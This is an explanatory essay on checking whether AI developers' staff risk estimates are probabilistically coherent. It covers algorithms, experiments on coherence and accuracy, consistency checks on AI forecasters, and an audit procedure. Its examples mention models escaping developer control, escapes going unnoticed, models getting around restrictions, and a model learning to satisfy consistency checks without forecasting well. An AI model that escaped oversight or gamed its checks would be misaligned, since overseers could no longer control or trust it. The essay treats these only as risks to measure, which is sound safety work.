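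The method is easiest to follow as a search for a sure gain:

1. Start with a few atoms, or even one.
2. Find the stakes, none above $1, that guarantee the auditor the largest gain in every atom on the list. This is a small linear program.
3. Search all logically possible atoms, including those not on the list, for the one where these stakes do worst.
4. If they do worse there than the guaranteed gain, add that atom to the list and go back to step 2.
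5. Otherwise, stop. A guaranteed gain above zero proves incoherence, and the stakes are the certificate. A guaranteed gain of zero means that the answers are coherent, and the dual of the small program supplies a distribution that fits.

The employee with the four-question questionnaire gave 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.45 for "A or B" and 0.08 for C, a serious incident. Her questionnaire has only five atoms, so column generation isn't necessary, but the example shows the method's steps. A stake of +1 means the auditor buys a ticket from her, and −1 means the auditor sells her one.

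| Round | Atom added to the list | Stakes on A, B, "A or B", C | Guaranteed gain on the list | Worst result in any atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither A nor B | −1, −1, −1, −1 | $1.03 | −$2.97, for A and B with an incident |
| 2 | A and B, with an incident | −1, +1, −1, +1 | $0.47 | −$1.53, for A only |
| 3 | A only | +1, −1, −1, +1 | $0.27 | −$1.73, for B only |
| 4 | B only | +1, +1, −1, −1 | $0.03 | $0.03 |

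In the first round, the auditor considers only the atom where nothing happens, so selling her all four tickets looks like a sure profit. The search then finds the atom where all four tickets pay out. Each new atom rules out another flawed strategy. In round 4, no atom gives the auditor less than 3 cents, so the search ends with the same certificate as before. It never had to add the fifth atom, A and B without an incident.

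If she had given 0.04 for C, her answers would be coherent. The first three rounds would add the same atoms, and round 4 would leave a guaranteed gain of 1 cent. The search would then find that the auditor loses 99 cents in the fifth atom. Adding that atom would reduce the gain to zero, and the program would return a distribution with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.01 and 0.04.

Step 3 is the hard part, because the auditor can't go through millions of atoms one by one and needs a solver to search them. The auditor can represent each event by a variable that must be 0 or 1 and write the logic as inequalities, so that "C requires A" becomes c ≤ a. An integer program then finds the atom with the worst result. Alternatively, *Extending Description Logic EL++ with Linear Constraints on the Probability of Axioms* (2019) turns the search for a useful atom into a SAT problem. If the solver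 finds no such atom and the answers still don't fit, the answers are inconsistent.

Other versions start differently. The algorithm in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* allows logically impossible atoms in its starting list, with a penalty of 1 for each unit of probability assigned to them. It then generates possible atoms to replace them. The answers are coherent if it can reduce the total penalty to zero.

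### How large a questionnaire can get

By the early 1990s, programs had solved problems with 140 basic events and 300 statements, although 140 events can have about 10⁴² combinations. *Implementing an Efficient SAT Solver for Probabilistic DL* (Klinov and Parsia, 2010) reports that later methods handled 800 to 1,000 statements. A staff questionnaire with a few dozen questions is much smaller. A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to stop an auditor, although these results don't guarantee that every questionnaire of that size can be checked in a reasonable time, because the problem is hard in the worst case.

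Combining the full program with simple rules also helps. *Merging the Local and Global Approaches to Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2004) first applies rules to small groups of statements, which tightens the bounds with little computation. Column generation then finishes sooner because it starts from those bounds, and its result shows whether the rules had already found the best ones.

Predd and colleagues go further and check only small groups of events. They look for the coherent estimates closest to a whole panel's answers, measured by the sum of squared changes. For Alice, Bob and Chris, these are 0.675 for p and 0.15 for both q and "p and q". Finding the closest estimates exactly is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm takes groups of at most three events, such as p, q and "p and q", and makes each group coherent in turn, repeating the cycle until the numbers settle. On a 1 GHz computer,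 it took about 10 seconds to process a panel of 47 people who had judged 1,598 events, while an earlier method needed several hours.

With this faster method, the result may be coherent in every group but not as a whole. Checking groups of three, for example, would have missed the incoherence in the employee's answers to the four-question questionnaire, because they clash only when all four are taken together.

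Small groups are enough for some questionnaires. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) shows that the linear program stays small if the events have low *treewidth*, a measure of how far their connections are from forming a tree. Two events are connected if they appear in the same constraint. A chain, where each event is connected only to the next, has a treewidth of 1, and loops increase it.

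If the 24 risks formed a chain, and each question concerned only one risk or two neighbours, the auditor could use a separate small distribution for each of the 23 neighbouring pairs. Each distribution would cover four combinations, and any two that share a risk would have to give it the same probability. This would take 92 unknowns instead of 16,777,216, or, with all five levels of harm, 23 × 25 = 575 instead of about 60 million billion. Any set of small distributions that meets this condition can be joined into one distribution over all the risks.

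This shortcut doesn't work when the linked events form a loop. Suppose a respondent considers three events and is certain that exactly one event in each pair will happen. If each event has a 50% chance, the answers about each pair are coherent, and the pairs agree with one another. But each event either happens or doesn't, so at least two of the three must have the same outcome, and the answers together are incoherent. The auditor therefore has to check all three events as one group, and each event added to a group doubles the number of possible combinations.

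The question about at least one catastrophe seems to be the worst case, because it connects all 24 risks at once. The auditor can avoid a group of 24 by adding helper events for "at least one of the first two risks", "at least one of the first three", and so on. Each helper depends only on the previous one and one new risk, so no group needs more than three events unless other questions connect the risks in further ways.

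## Experiments on whether incoherence predicts error

An auditor who finds incoherent answers will want to know whether they are also less accurate than other people's. Researchers can't check this for estimates of catastrophic risk, but they have tested it on questions with known answers, first with people and later with AI models. Making people's incoherent answers coherent improved the answers' accuracy. Incoherence was a less reliable sign of who was wrong, and how well it predicted error depended heavily on the kind of question.

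### Measuring and repairing incoherence

The employee who answered the four-question questionnaire gave 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.45 for "A or B" and 0.08 for C, an incident that requires both A and B. Her answers for A and B should add up to at least the sum of the other two, but they fall short by 0.03.

If the auditor moves every answer by the same amount, the smallest change that makes them coherent is 0.0075, a quarter of the shortfall, which gives 0.3075, 0.2075, 0.4425 and 0.0725. This is also the *least-squares repair*, the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared changes. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) credits Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi with introducing this approach in 2006 and describes its idea as "minimal mutilation". Experiments on people usually measure incoherence as the distance between the original and repaired answers, which for the employee is √(4 ×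 0.0075²) = 0.015.

By the accuracy theorem, the repair lowers her quadratic penalty whatever happens, but the guaranteed improvement is only 4 × 0.0075² = 0.000225. It is larger, about 0.015, only if A and B both happen without an incident.

Walley and colleagues suggest two other measures. Both treat each answer as a pair of prices, one for a ticket on the event and one for a ticket on its opposite, and measure how far the prices must fall for the answers to be consistent. The *uniform reduction* takes the same amount off every price, and the *proportional reduction* takes off the same percentage. For the employee, the uniform reduction is 0.0075 and the proportional reduction is 1.48%. In the football example, where the uniform reduction was 0.05, the proportional reduction is one-eleventh, or about 9%.

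Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane measure incoherence as a rate of loss, dividing the amount a person is sure to lose by the size of her bets. Without the division, doubling the stakes would double the measured incoherence. The two reductions can be read as such rates. With one $1 ticket on each question, the employee is sure to lose 3 cents. Dividing this by the $4 at stake gives 0.0075, the uniform reduction. The most she could lose on each ticket taken separately is 70, 80, 45 and 8 cents, or $2.03 in total. Dividing the 3 cents by $2.03 gives 1.48%, the proportional reduction.

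These measures can lead to different repairs, and none of them identifies the mistaken answer.

| Question | Her answer | Equal changes | Proportional reduction | Least squares if C was a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.3075 | 0.3103 | 0.3025 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.2075 | 0.2118 | 0.2025 |
| A or B | 0.45 | 0.4425 | 0.4433 | 0.4475 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.0725 | 0.0788 | 0.0575 |

In the last column, the auditor assumes that the first three answers are based on tests, and so counts squared changes to them nine times as heavily as squared changes to C. The factor of nine can't be derived from the arithmetic. Suppose the best-informed judge would give 0.30, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.02, so that only C was wrong. Equal-sized changes to all four answers would then make the first three worse and correct an eighth of the error in C.

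### Fifty intelligence analysts

Real respondents can be far more incoherent than this employee. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British intelligence analysts an invented case about a detained person who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a particular language. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities for the four tribes, calculated from this information, are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

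Half the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies teach, and the other half worked however they liked. Their four probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.77 with the technique and 1.54 without it. When the same analysts judged only whether the person was friendly or hostile, where two tribes were friendly and two were hostile, their two probabilities added up to about 1.

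Psychologists call this the *unpacking effect*. People give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. Mandel had found it earlier in students' forecasts of terrorism. Their estimates for attacks by Al Qaeda and by anyone else added up, on average, to 2.4 times their estimate for terrorism as a whole. A developer that asks its staff about eight pathways to a catastrophe one at a time should therefore expect a higher total than from a single question.

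The least-squares repair reduced the analysts' average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the repaired answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original. Simply dividing each analyst's four answers by their total worked slightly better than least squares, with an average error of 0.13 before averaging across analysts.

These gains are large, but they depend little on what the analysts knew. Mandel and colleagues also generated random answers between 0 and 1, which had an average error of 0.33. Repair cut that error by 36%, to 0.21, so it improved random answers about as much as it improved those of trained analysts. Averaging across people also reduced the error of random answers to a comparable degree.

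Repair worked because the correct answers had to add up to 1. Answers that add up to 1.5 or more are too high on average, and lowering them removes the excess. Repair cannot show which tribe is most likely, because least squares subtracts the same amount from every answer unless that would push one below zero. The analysts ranked the tribes poorly, with an average rank correlation of less than 0.3 between their answers and the correct ones.

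The answers to a risk questionnaire seldom have to add up to a fixed total. If a respondent gives 2% to a model escaping and 5% to a model escaping and then killing someone, the least-squares repair changes both to 3.5%. Both true risks could still be a hundred times lower, or several times higher.

### Giving coherent people more weight

An auditor could also leave the answers unchanged and give coherent people more weight in the pooled estimate. A common formula gives each person a weight of e^(−βd), where *d* is the distance between her original and repaired answers and β sets how quickly the weight falls as *d* grows. Mandel and colleagues used β = 5. An analyst who answered 0.5 for all four tribes would have a distance of 0.5 and count for 8% as much as a perfectly coherent colleague. The employee, with a distance of 0.015, would count for 93% as much.

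The idea grew out of work on panels whose members contradict themselves and skip questions. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) address this problem in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, and their weighting improved group forecasts about sports and the economy. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, applied weights to nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. The weighted version was significantly more accurate than repair alone. The study had around 30 answers per person, far more material for judging someone's coherence than a survey of 16 employees provides.

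In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) report improvements of up to 30% over a plain average of the original answers. Fifty-eight psychology students gave probabilities for four linked statements on each of 60 topics. For the moon landing, for example, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Thirty students saw each topic's four statements spaced far apart among the other topics, and 28 saw them one after another.

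The 30% combines the gains from repairing answers and from weighting people. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) isolates the second gain by repairing everyone's answers first and then comparing weighted averages with plain ones. It does this for the students and for a task in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics. The analysts' results allow the same comparison.

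| Who answered | Task | Effect of weighting on the error of the repaired average |
|---|---|---|
| 58 students | General knowledge | Up to 21.4% lower |
| 2,858 participants | Probabilities calculated from statistics | Up to 38.0% lower |
| 50 intelligence analysts | Probabilities calculated from statistics | Slightly higher |

Subtracting 21.4% from 30% doesn't give the share due to repair, because the two studies score errors differently. The "up to" figures are best cases from hundreds of combinations of formula, strength of weighting and group size. For the students, the best case was a group of 100, which Collins and colleagues simulated by drawing repeatedly from about 30 real people. An auditor who has to choose a formula before knowing the answers should expect a smaller improvement.

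Collins and colleagues give two reasons why coherent answers can also be accurate. In the turtle task, the rule that makes the answers coherent also makes them correct. On general-knowledge questions, coherence can be a sign that a person knows the answer. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give a probability of 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to "one of the two", and these answers are coherent even if she has never heard of probability theory.

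This second explanation predicts that weighting should work better when the linked statements are far apart, and the experiment confirmed this. A student who sees the statements together can make her answers add up without knowing anything about the moon landing. When 60 or more questions separate them, she would have to remember her earlier figures, while someone who knows the facts stays coherent without trying.

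Coherence can also be accidental. In the turtle task, four people answered 0.5 to everything. Their answers were perfectly coherent but wrong by about 0.25 on average, and the weighting that penalized incoherence most gave them as much influence as the best participants. Larger groups were more likely to include one of the four, so beyond a certain size, adding people made the weighted average slightly worse.

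Collins and colleagues weighted each student's answer on one topic by her coherence on the other 59, and the result is the most discouraging one for an auditor. The weighting helped a little when the statements were far apart and hardly at all when they were together. It worked better in the turtle task, where the calculations all draw on much the same skill. Coherence therefore seems to be some evidence of a person's grasp of the question at hand, but not much evidence of her general reliability.

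Earlier studies by George Wright and others found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues reply that those studies were too small, and that the studies' measure of incoherence, unlike their measure of inaccuracy, let errors in opposite directions cancel out. As evidence for a link, they note that superforecasters, the most accurate 2% in a large forecasting tournament, are more coherent than other forecasters.

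### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

AI models can answer thousands of linked questions, so they allow larger tests than people do. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. The outcomes all dated from 2024, too late to be in the models' training data. From questions like these, they built logically linked groups, such as an event and its opposite, and asked the model each question separately.

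Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency mainly by the largest total profit a trader could guarantee in a market where the model's probabilities are the opening prices. The trader may move each price. If the trader moves an event's price from *p* to *q*, the profit in dollars is the natural logarithm of q/p if the event happens, and of (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. Probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite allow a guaranteed profit of about $0.01, and the researchers counted $0.01 or more as a failed check.

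The table shows the correlation between inconsistency scores and forecasting error across the models, for seven of the ten checks and for all ten together. A correlation of 1 would mean that error rose in a straight line with inconsistency, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
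| "A and B" lies within the bounds set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A narrow event is no likelier than a broader one | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A or B" lies within the bounds set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks predicted error best, which is encouraging for risk work because many of its arguments are chains of conditional steps. The simplest checks predicted error much less well. On the news questions, models that were less consistent between a statement and its opposite tended to be slightly more accurate.

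However, more capable models tend to forecast both more accurately and more consistently, which could explain much of the correlation. Paleka and colleagues also correlated forecasting error with the models' error rates on a general exam of college-level knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the bottom row of the table. A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random variation in the forecasts, correlated more strongly with forecasting error, at 0.85 and 0.66. The sample of models was small, and Paleka and colleagues left out any that forecast worse than someone who always says 50%. They caution that later models may not follow the same pattern.

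These correlations compare forecasters with one another. They don't show whether a particular model's most inconsistent answers are its least accurate ones, which an auditor with a single questionnaire would need to know.

Even capable models often failed the checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 41% of the basic conditional checks on the website questions. In 27% of cases, it rated a narrow event clearly more likely than a broader one.

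Paleka and colleagues then tried to repair inconsistent forecasts. Their program takes a question, generates linked ones, has GPT-4o mini answer them all, and adjusts the original answer to be more consistent with the others. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

This doesn't contradict the accuracy theorem, which concerns the total penalty on a group of answers. The program kept only one answer from each group. If a model gives 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to a rewording of it, the repair changes both to 0.55. The total penalty falls whether or not the event happens, but the answer to the original question becomes less accurate if it doesn't.

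The result also means that a forecaster can become more consistent without becoming better informed. For example, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn to satisfy the checks instead of forecasting well.

Nevertheless, they released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, to compare forecasters before the outcomes are known. Once the questions resolve, researchers can test whether the correlation holds over longer periods.

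### AI panels for risk estimates

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replace the human panel in a Delphi study with copies of an AI model in different expert roles. They use these panels to estimate risks, such as the probability that a ransomware attack succeeds when the attacker has help from AI.

No one can score such a probability, even after an attack, because one successful attack is compatible with a success rate of 5% or 95%. Lorenz and Fritz therefore propose two tests that any reliable estimator must pass, neither of which is coherence. Its estimates should be accurate on similar quantities that someone can measure, and they should improve when it receives relevant evidence.

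For the measurable quantities, Lorenz and Fritz used the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They gave the panel the results of all the agents but one, and the panel estimated the missing result. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, and the correlation with the true rates was at least 0.91. When they hid the names of the agents and tasks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one set and below zero on the other two. The panels' estimates also agreed with those of human experts on most of the quantities in three earlier studies.

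These are good results for filling in a missing success rate. An error of five percentage points matters little for a rate of 40%, but it would be 50 times as large as a risk of 0.1%. The panels did worst on the kinds of estimates that matter most in forecasting a catastrophe. In one set of tasks, their largest error came when the missing agent was better than every agent they had seen. They differed most from human experts on long-range projections and on counts with no upper limit.

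An auditor could easily add a coherence check, because asking an AI panel again takes little effort. In the comparisons with human experts, each AI panellist could see its own earlier answers, which Lorenz and Fritz note makes related estimates more coherent but less independent. The students' results suggest that coherence is more informative when respondents can't consult their earlier figures, so the auditor should put each question to a fresh copy of the model.

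Estimates may also clash because the question is ambiguous. In the ransomware study, the AI panels' estimates differed systematically from those of the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz read the panels' reasoning and traced the difference to ambiguity about what the probability was conditional on. With clearer instructions, the panels gave consistent estimates.

### From settled questions to rare catastrophes

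Of these results, the general-knowledge one probably applies least to a staff survey about catastrophic risk. It relied on people who knew that Armstrong was first, and nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe in that way. A respondent who gives coherent estimates may have thought hard about the question, or may just have noticed that two questions were linked.

The results on conditional estimates seem more relevant to a developer's risk estimates. If a risk depends on a chain of steps and the staff have good evidence on each one, combining the steps' probabilities correctly should make the total more accurate, as it did in the turtle task. But that task supplied correct statistics to start from, and careful multiplication doesn't help much if the probability of the first step is a guess.

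The way researchers measure incoherence also works poorly for rare events. Suppose the respondent gives 2% to a model escaping and 5% to a model escaping and killing someone. Under the profit measure of Paleka and colleagues, a trader would move both prices to about 3.2% and be guaranteed only 0.7 cents. She would pass the check despite her obvious mistake. If she had said 0.01% and 0.1%, a tenfold contradiction, the guaranteed profit would be about 0.05 cents. For small probabilities, an auditor should look at the ratio between contradictory answers as well as the difference.

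Researchers probably could not repeat these experiments on catastrophes, either. Suppose one employee puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% under the first estimate and 99% under the second. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely favour the second estimate over the first, and researchers would learn almost nothing about whether the more coherent employee was more accurate.

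A developer could instead score its staff's forecasts of related events that happen often enough to count, such as how many times a model will get around its restrictions in the next six months. The student experiment gives little reason to think that coherence on one topic predicts accuracy on another, but the turtle task suggests that it does to some extent when both questions call for the same reasoning. The scored questions should therefore resemble the steps in the developer's risk model as closely as possible. Good scores would show that staff can judge frequent failures, which may be a different skill from judging a failure that has never happened.

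## How an outside auditor could run the check, and how it could be defeated

An auditor would probably need to write a new questionnaire, because the tick-boxes and verbal ratings developers now use are too vague to reveal most contradictions. No developer is known to have followed the procedure below, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

### The procedure

1. Take the claim from the developer's own report, and define every event in it with a date and a threshold.
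2. Write down the logical links between the events before anyone answers.
3. Ask some questions that overlap, so that answers can clash.
4. Let people give any percentage, a range or no answer.
5. Test each person's answers separately.
6. Send each certificate privately to the person whose answers clash, and let that person revise them.
7. Compute the bounds that the final answers place on the claim.
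8. Publish the questions, the links, the number of missing answers and the bounds.

Suppose a developer says that the chance of an escaped model killing someone in 2027 is below 1%. "Escape" needs a definition that any two readers would apply in the same way, such as a model running for at least an hour on a computer that neither the developer nor a customer controls. The auditor could then ask four questions about 2027:

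- How likely is it that a model escapes?
- If a model escapes, how likely is it that an escape goes unnoticed for 24 hours?
- How likely is it that a model escapes and the escape goes unnoticed for 24 hours?
- If a model escapes, how likely is it that an escaped model kills someone?

The third answer must equal the product of the first two, so these three answers can be inconsistent. The answer about deaths can't be inconsistent with the others, but multiplying it by the chance of an escape gives the figure in the developer's claim.

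People round their answers, so the auditor should also decide in advance how much rounding to allow. Someone who answers 3%, 30% and 1% to the first three questions has made no real mistake, although 3% of 30% is 0.9%. If the auditor reads "1%" as anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, these answers pass.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) split a risk scenario into measurable steps and ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each. They prefer numbers because a forecast of a "significant" increase is hard to prove wrong. They also note that numbers allow firm limits, such as the US aviation rule that certain catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. An auditor could use these steps as the events in the check, but would have to treat the experts' ranges as credible intervals, not as prices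 for bets.

### A sample finding

The published result could be as short as this:

> The auditor tested the claim that the chance of an escaped model killing someone in 2027 is below 1%. Of the 40 employees invited, 33 replied. Three gave incoherent answers at first, and two of them revised their answers. Of the 32 people with coherent final answers, 20 put the chance below 1%, four put it at 1% or more, and eight gave answers that fit either, including five who skipped the question about deaths. The average estimate of the 32 lies between 0.5% and 3.0%. If the seven who did not reply and the one whose answers stayed incoherent could hold any opinion, the average for all 40 lies between 0.4% and 22.4%. The survey therefore does not show that the employees' average estimate is below 1%.

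The averages come from the bounds on each person's probability:

| What the final answers imply | People | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 20 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% or more | 4 | 3% | 6% |
| Could be either | 8 | 0.25% | 8% |
| No usable answers | 8 | 0% | 100% |

A developer could truthfully report that 32 of 33 respondents in the same survey gave coherent answers, which sounds reassuring but has no bearing on the claim. The width of the bounds shows how much the staff's answers leave undetermined.

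Anthropic's August Risk Report shows why the width of a published range matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". If Anthropic had published a range that included 2, readers would have known about this doubt.

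### Ways to defeat the check

The easiest way to pass is to give very wide ranges. A respondent who answers "0 to 100%" to every question cannot contradict herself, and a manager could encourage the whole staff to do the same. Everyone would pass, but the bounds on the developer's claim would also be 0 and 100%, so the survey would not support the claim. Readers would see this only if the auditor published the bounds next to the number of people who passed.

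A developer could also fill the questionnaire with unrelated events, for which any answers are coherent. To show how demanding a questionnaire is, the auditor can calculate how often random answers would pass:

| Questionnaire | Share of random answers that pass |
|---|---|
| Any number of unrelated events | All |
| A model escaping; an escaped model killing someone | 1 in 2 |
| Dangerous capability (A); safeguard failure (B); "A or B"; serious incident (C) | 1 in 24 |

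The last row is the four-question example from earlier, where the coherent answers fill 1/24 of the space of possible answers. Real people don't answer at random, so many more than 1 in 24 of them would pass. But if random answers always pass, nobody could have failed the questionnaire.

Coached or copied answers are harder to deal with, because a manager can circulate a coherent set. One defence is to give people different versions of the questions. Suppose the circulated answers are 2% for an escape, 10% for an escape going unnoticed if one happens, and 0.2% for an unnoticed escape. Half the staff get a version that instead asks how likely they are to notice every escape within 24 hours. Anyone who copies 10% as the answer implies a 90% chance that an escape goes unnoticed. That would make the chance of an unnoticed escape 1.8%, nine times the copied 0.2%.

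This catches only careless copying, because anyone who understands the circulated answers will write 90% instead. The auditor should therefore send the questionnaire directly to staff, spread out the linked questions, and ask staff in private whether anyone suggested answers, although well-coached staff could still pass.

The certificates could be used to pressure worried employees. After its February survey, Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. An auditor should instead contact everyone whose answers conflict, whether they imply more risk or less, and use the same wording for all of them. The message should list the conflicting answers without suggesting new ones, because making the answers consistent doesn't reveal which one was wrong.

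Publishing the bounds from the first answers beside the final ones also helps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants developers to have time to fix findings before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw, but in a staff survey, managers could use that time to persuade staff to change their answers. Readers would see this only if they had both sets of bounds.

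Management can also influence the result by choosing which events staff are asked about. Defining "escape" only as a model copying itself to an outside computer leaves out a model that stays on the company's servers and takes control of outside machines from there. Staff could coherently give the narrow event a 0.1% chance and a broader event that includes both cases a 10% chance. The auditor should take the definitions from the developer's public claim and also ask about the same harm by any other route. OpenAI's own principles would help with this. Constantin reports that they require a safety claim to name the risks and conditions it covers, along with its assumptions and limits.

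Finally, a developer could withdraw from an audit that was going badly. In a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before that company approved the use of its non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges this weakness. It adds that METR's need for good relationships with the companies affected some decisions, including which redactions it contested. If the auditor announces the audit and publishes the questions before collecting answers, outsiders will at least notice if no result appears.

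### The cost of optional answers and privacy

Letting people skip questions makes contradictions harder to find. If people skip each question with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, the auditor can find 64% of the contradictions that involve two answers but only 41% of those that involve four. The auditor could miss even more, because someone who senses a contradiction may skip the question that would expose it.

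Requiring an answer to every question would probably be worse. A person with no opinion might type 50%, and the auditor couldn't tell this from a considered estimate. If the person leaves the answer blank, the bounds widen to reflect the missing estimate. In the sample finding, the eight employees without usable answers raise the upper bound on the average from 3.0% to 22.4%.

Privacy creates a similar conflict. The auditor must know which answers came from the same person, since answers from different people can contradict each other even when each person's own answers are coherent. But in a group of 16 people, a manager might recognize an employee from a few unusual figures, and an employee who expects this may give a safer answer or none. The auditor could store each person's answers under a random code and show the developer only totals.

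The public would then have to trust the auditor's calculations. A second auditor could repeat them on the coded answers under the same promise of confidentiality, but outsiders still couldn't check either auditor's work. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace has a similar problem because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In a letter to a UK parliamentary committee, Anthropic's UK head defended the redactions as protecting information that could help other AI developers, but accepted that they make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

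### Who could run it now

METR is probably in the best position to run the check, because of its work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, says that a METR team has begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the assessment it published in November, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

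These terms are better for a coherence check than the terms of METR's review of the February report, under which Anthropic could block publication. The results would also be fairly easy to publish, because a competitor could learn little about how to build a better model from the number of incoherent respondents or the bounds on the chance of an escape. Anthropic would have a stronger case for redacting detailed answers about how much AI speeds up its research.

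METR already interviews Anthropic's staff, so a short questionnaire for 40 people would be a modest addition. For the November assessment, METR held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and taking no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

At OpenAI, such a survey would be harder to carry out. In November, OpenAI announced assessment agreements with the AI research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people there for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If this rule covers survey answers, Apollo would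 almost certainly need OpenAI's attestation, because nobody can independently establish what probability an employee has in mind. Apollo is allowed to say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI also has some control over whom the assessors talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees OpenAI has not pre-approved contact Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Pre-approval is a serious problem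 for a coherence check because a company that chooses the respondents can shift the bounds even if every answer is honest and coherent.

The other agreements are less suited to a staff survey. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access that Transluce does not consider "employee-like". Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. METR will study misbehaviour in a large training run and probably also test OpenAI's monitoring.

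Any developer could run the check on its own staff. The public would have less reason to trust the result than an outside auditor's, but the developer could find and correct contradictions before relying on the answers.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both call for risk assessments from the developers of the most capable AI models, but Jackson and colleagues write that both laws largely leave the methods undefined. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by asking for risk models, but its language is so general that a regulator would probably struggle to use it to demand probabilities, let alone coherent ones.

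The Code calls for "state of the art" methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what the state of the art is. If coherence checks became common, a regulator could argue that the phrase includes them. For now, an auditor would depend mainly on the developer's consent.

### Would simpler changes achieve more?

After reviewing Anthropic's February survey, METR recommended easier improvements, such as a "below 1%" box, more neutral wording and more respondents. It also wanted Anthropic to describe what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

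These changes would arguably achieve more than a coherence check. Because the lowest box was "below 50%", even perfectly coherent answers could not have shown that the staff thought the risk was very low. A coherence check also can't detect leading questions, because wording that lowers every estimate can leave the answers consistent.

It also cannot make up for a small sample. Suppose one in ten employees thinks a model could soon replace a researcher. A random sample of 16 has a 19% chance of including none of them, compared with about 0.5% for a sample of 50.

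The main reply is that the check shows which question to ask next. In the sample finding, five people skipped the question about deaths, and their upper bounds on the developer's claim average 11%. They account for more than half of the upper bound on the average for the 32 coherent respondents. If each of them had put the chance of an escape leading to a death at 5% or less, that bound would have fallen from 3.0% to about 1.4%. So the auditor should go back to those five before inviting dozens more people.

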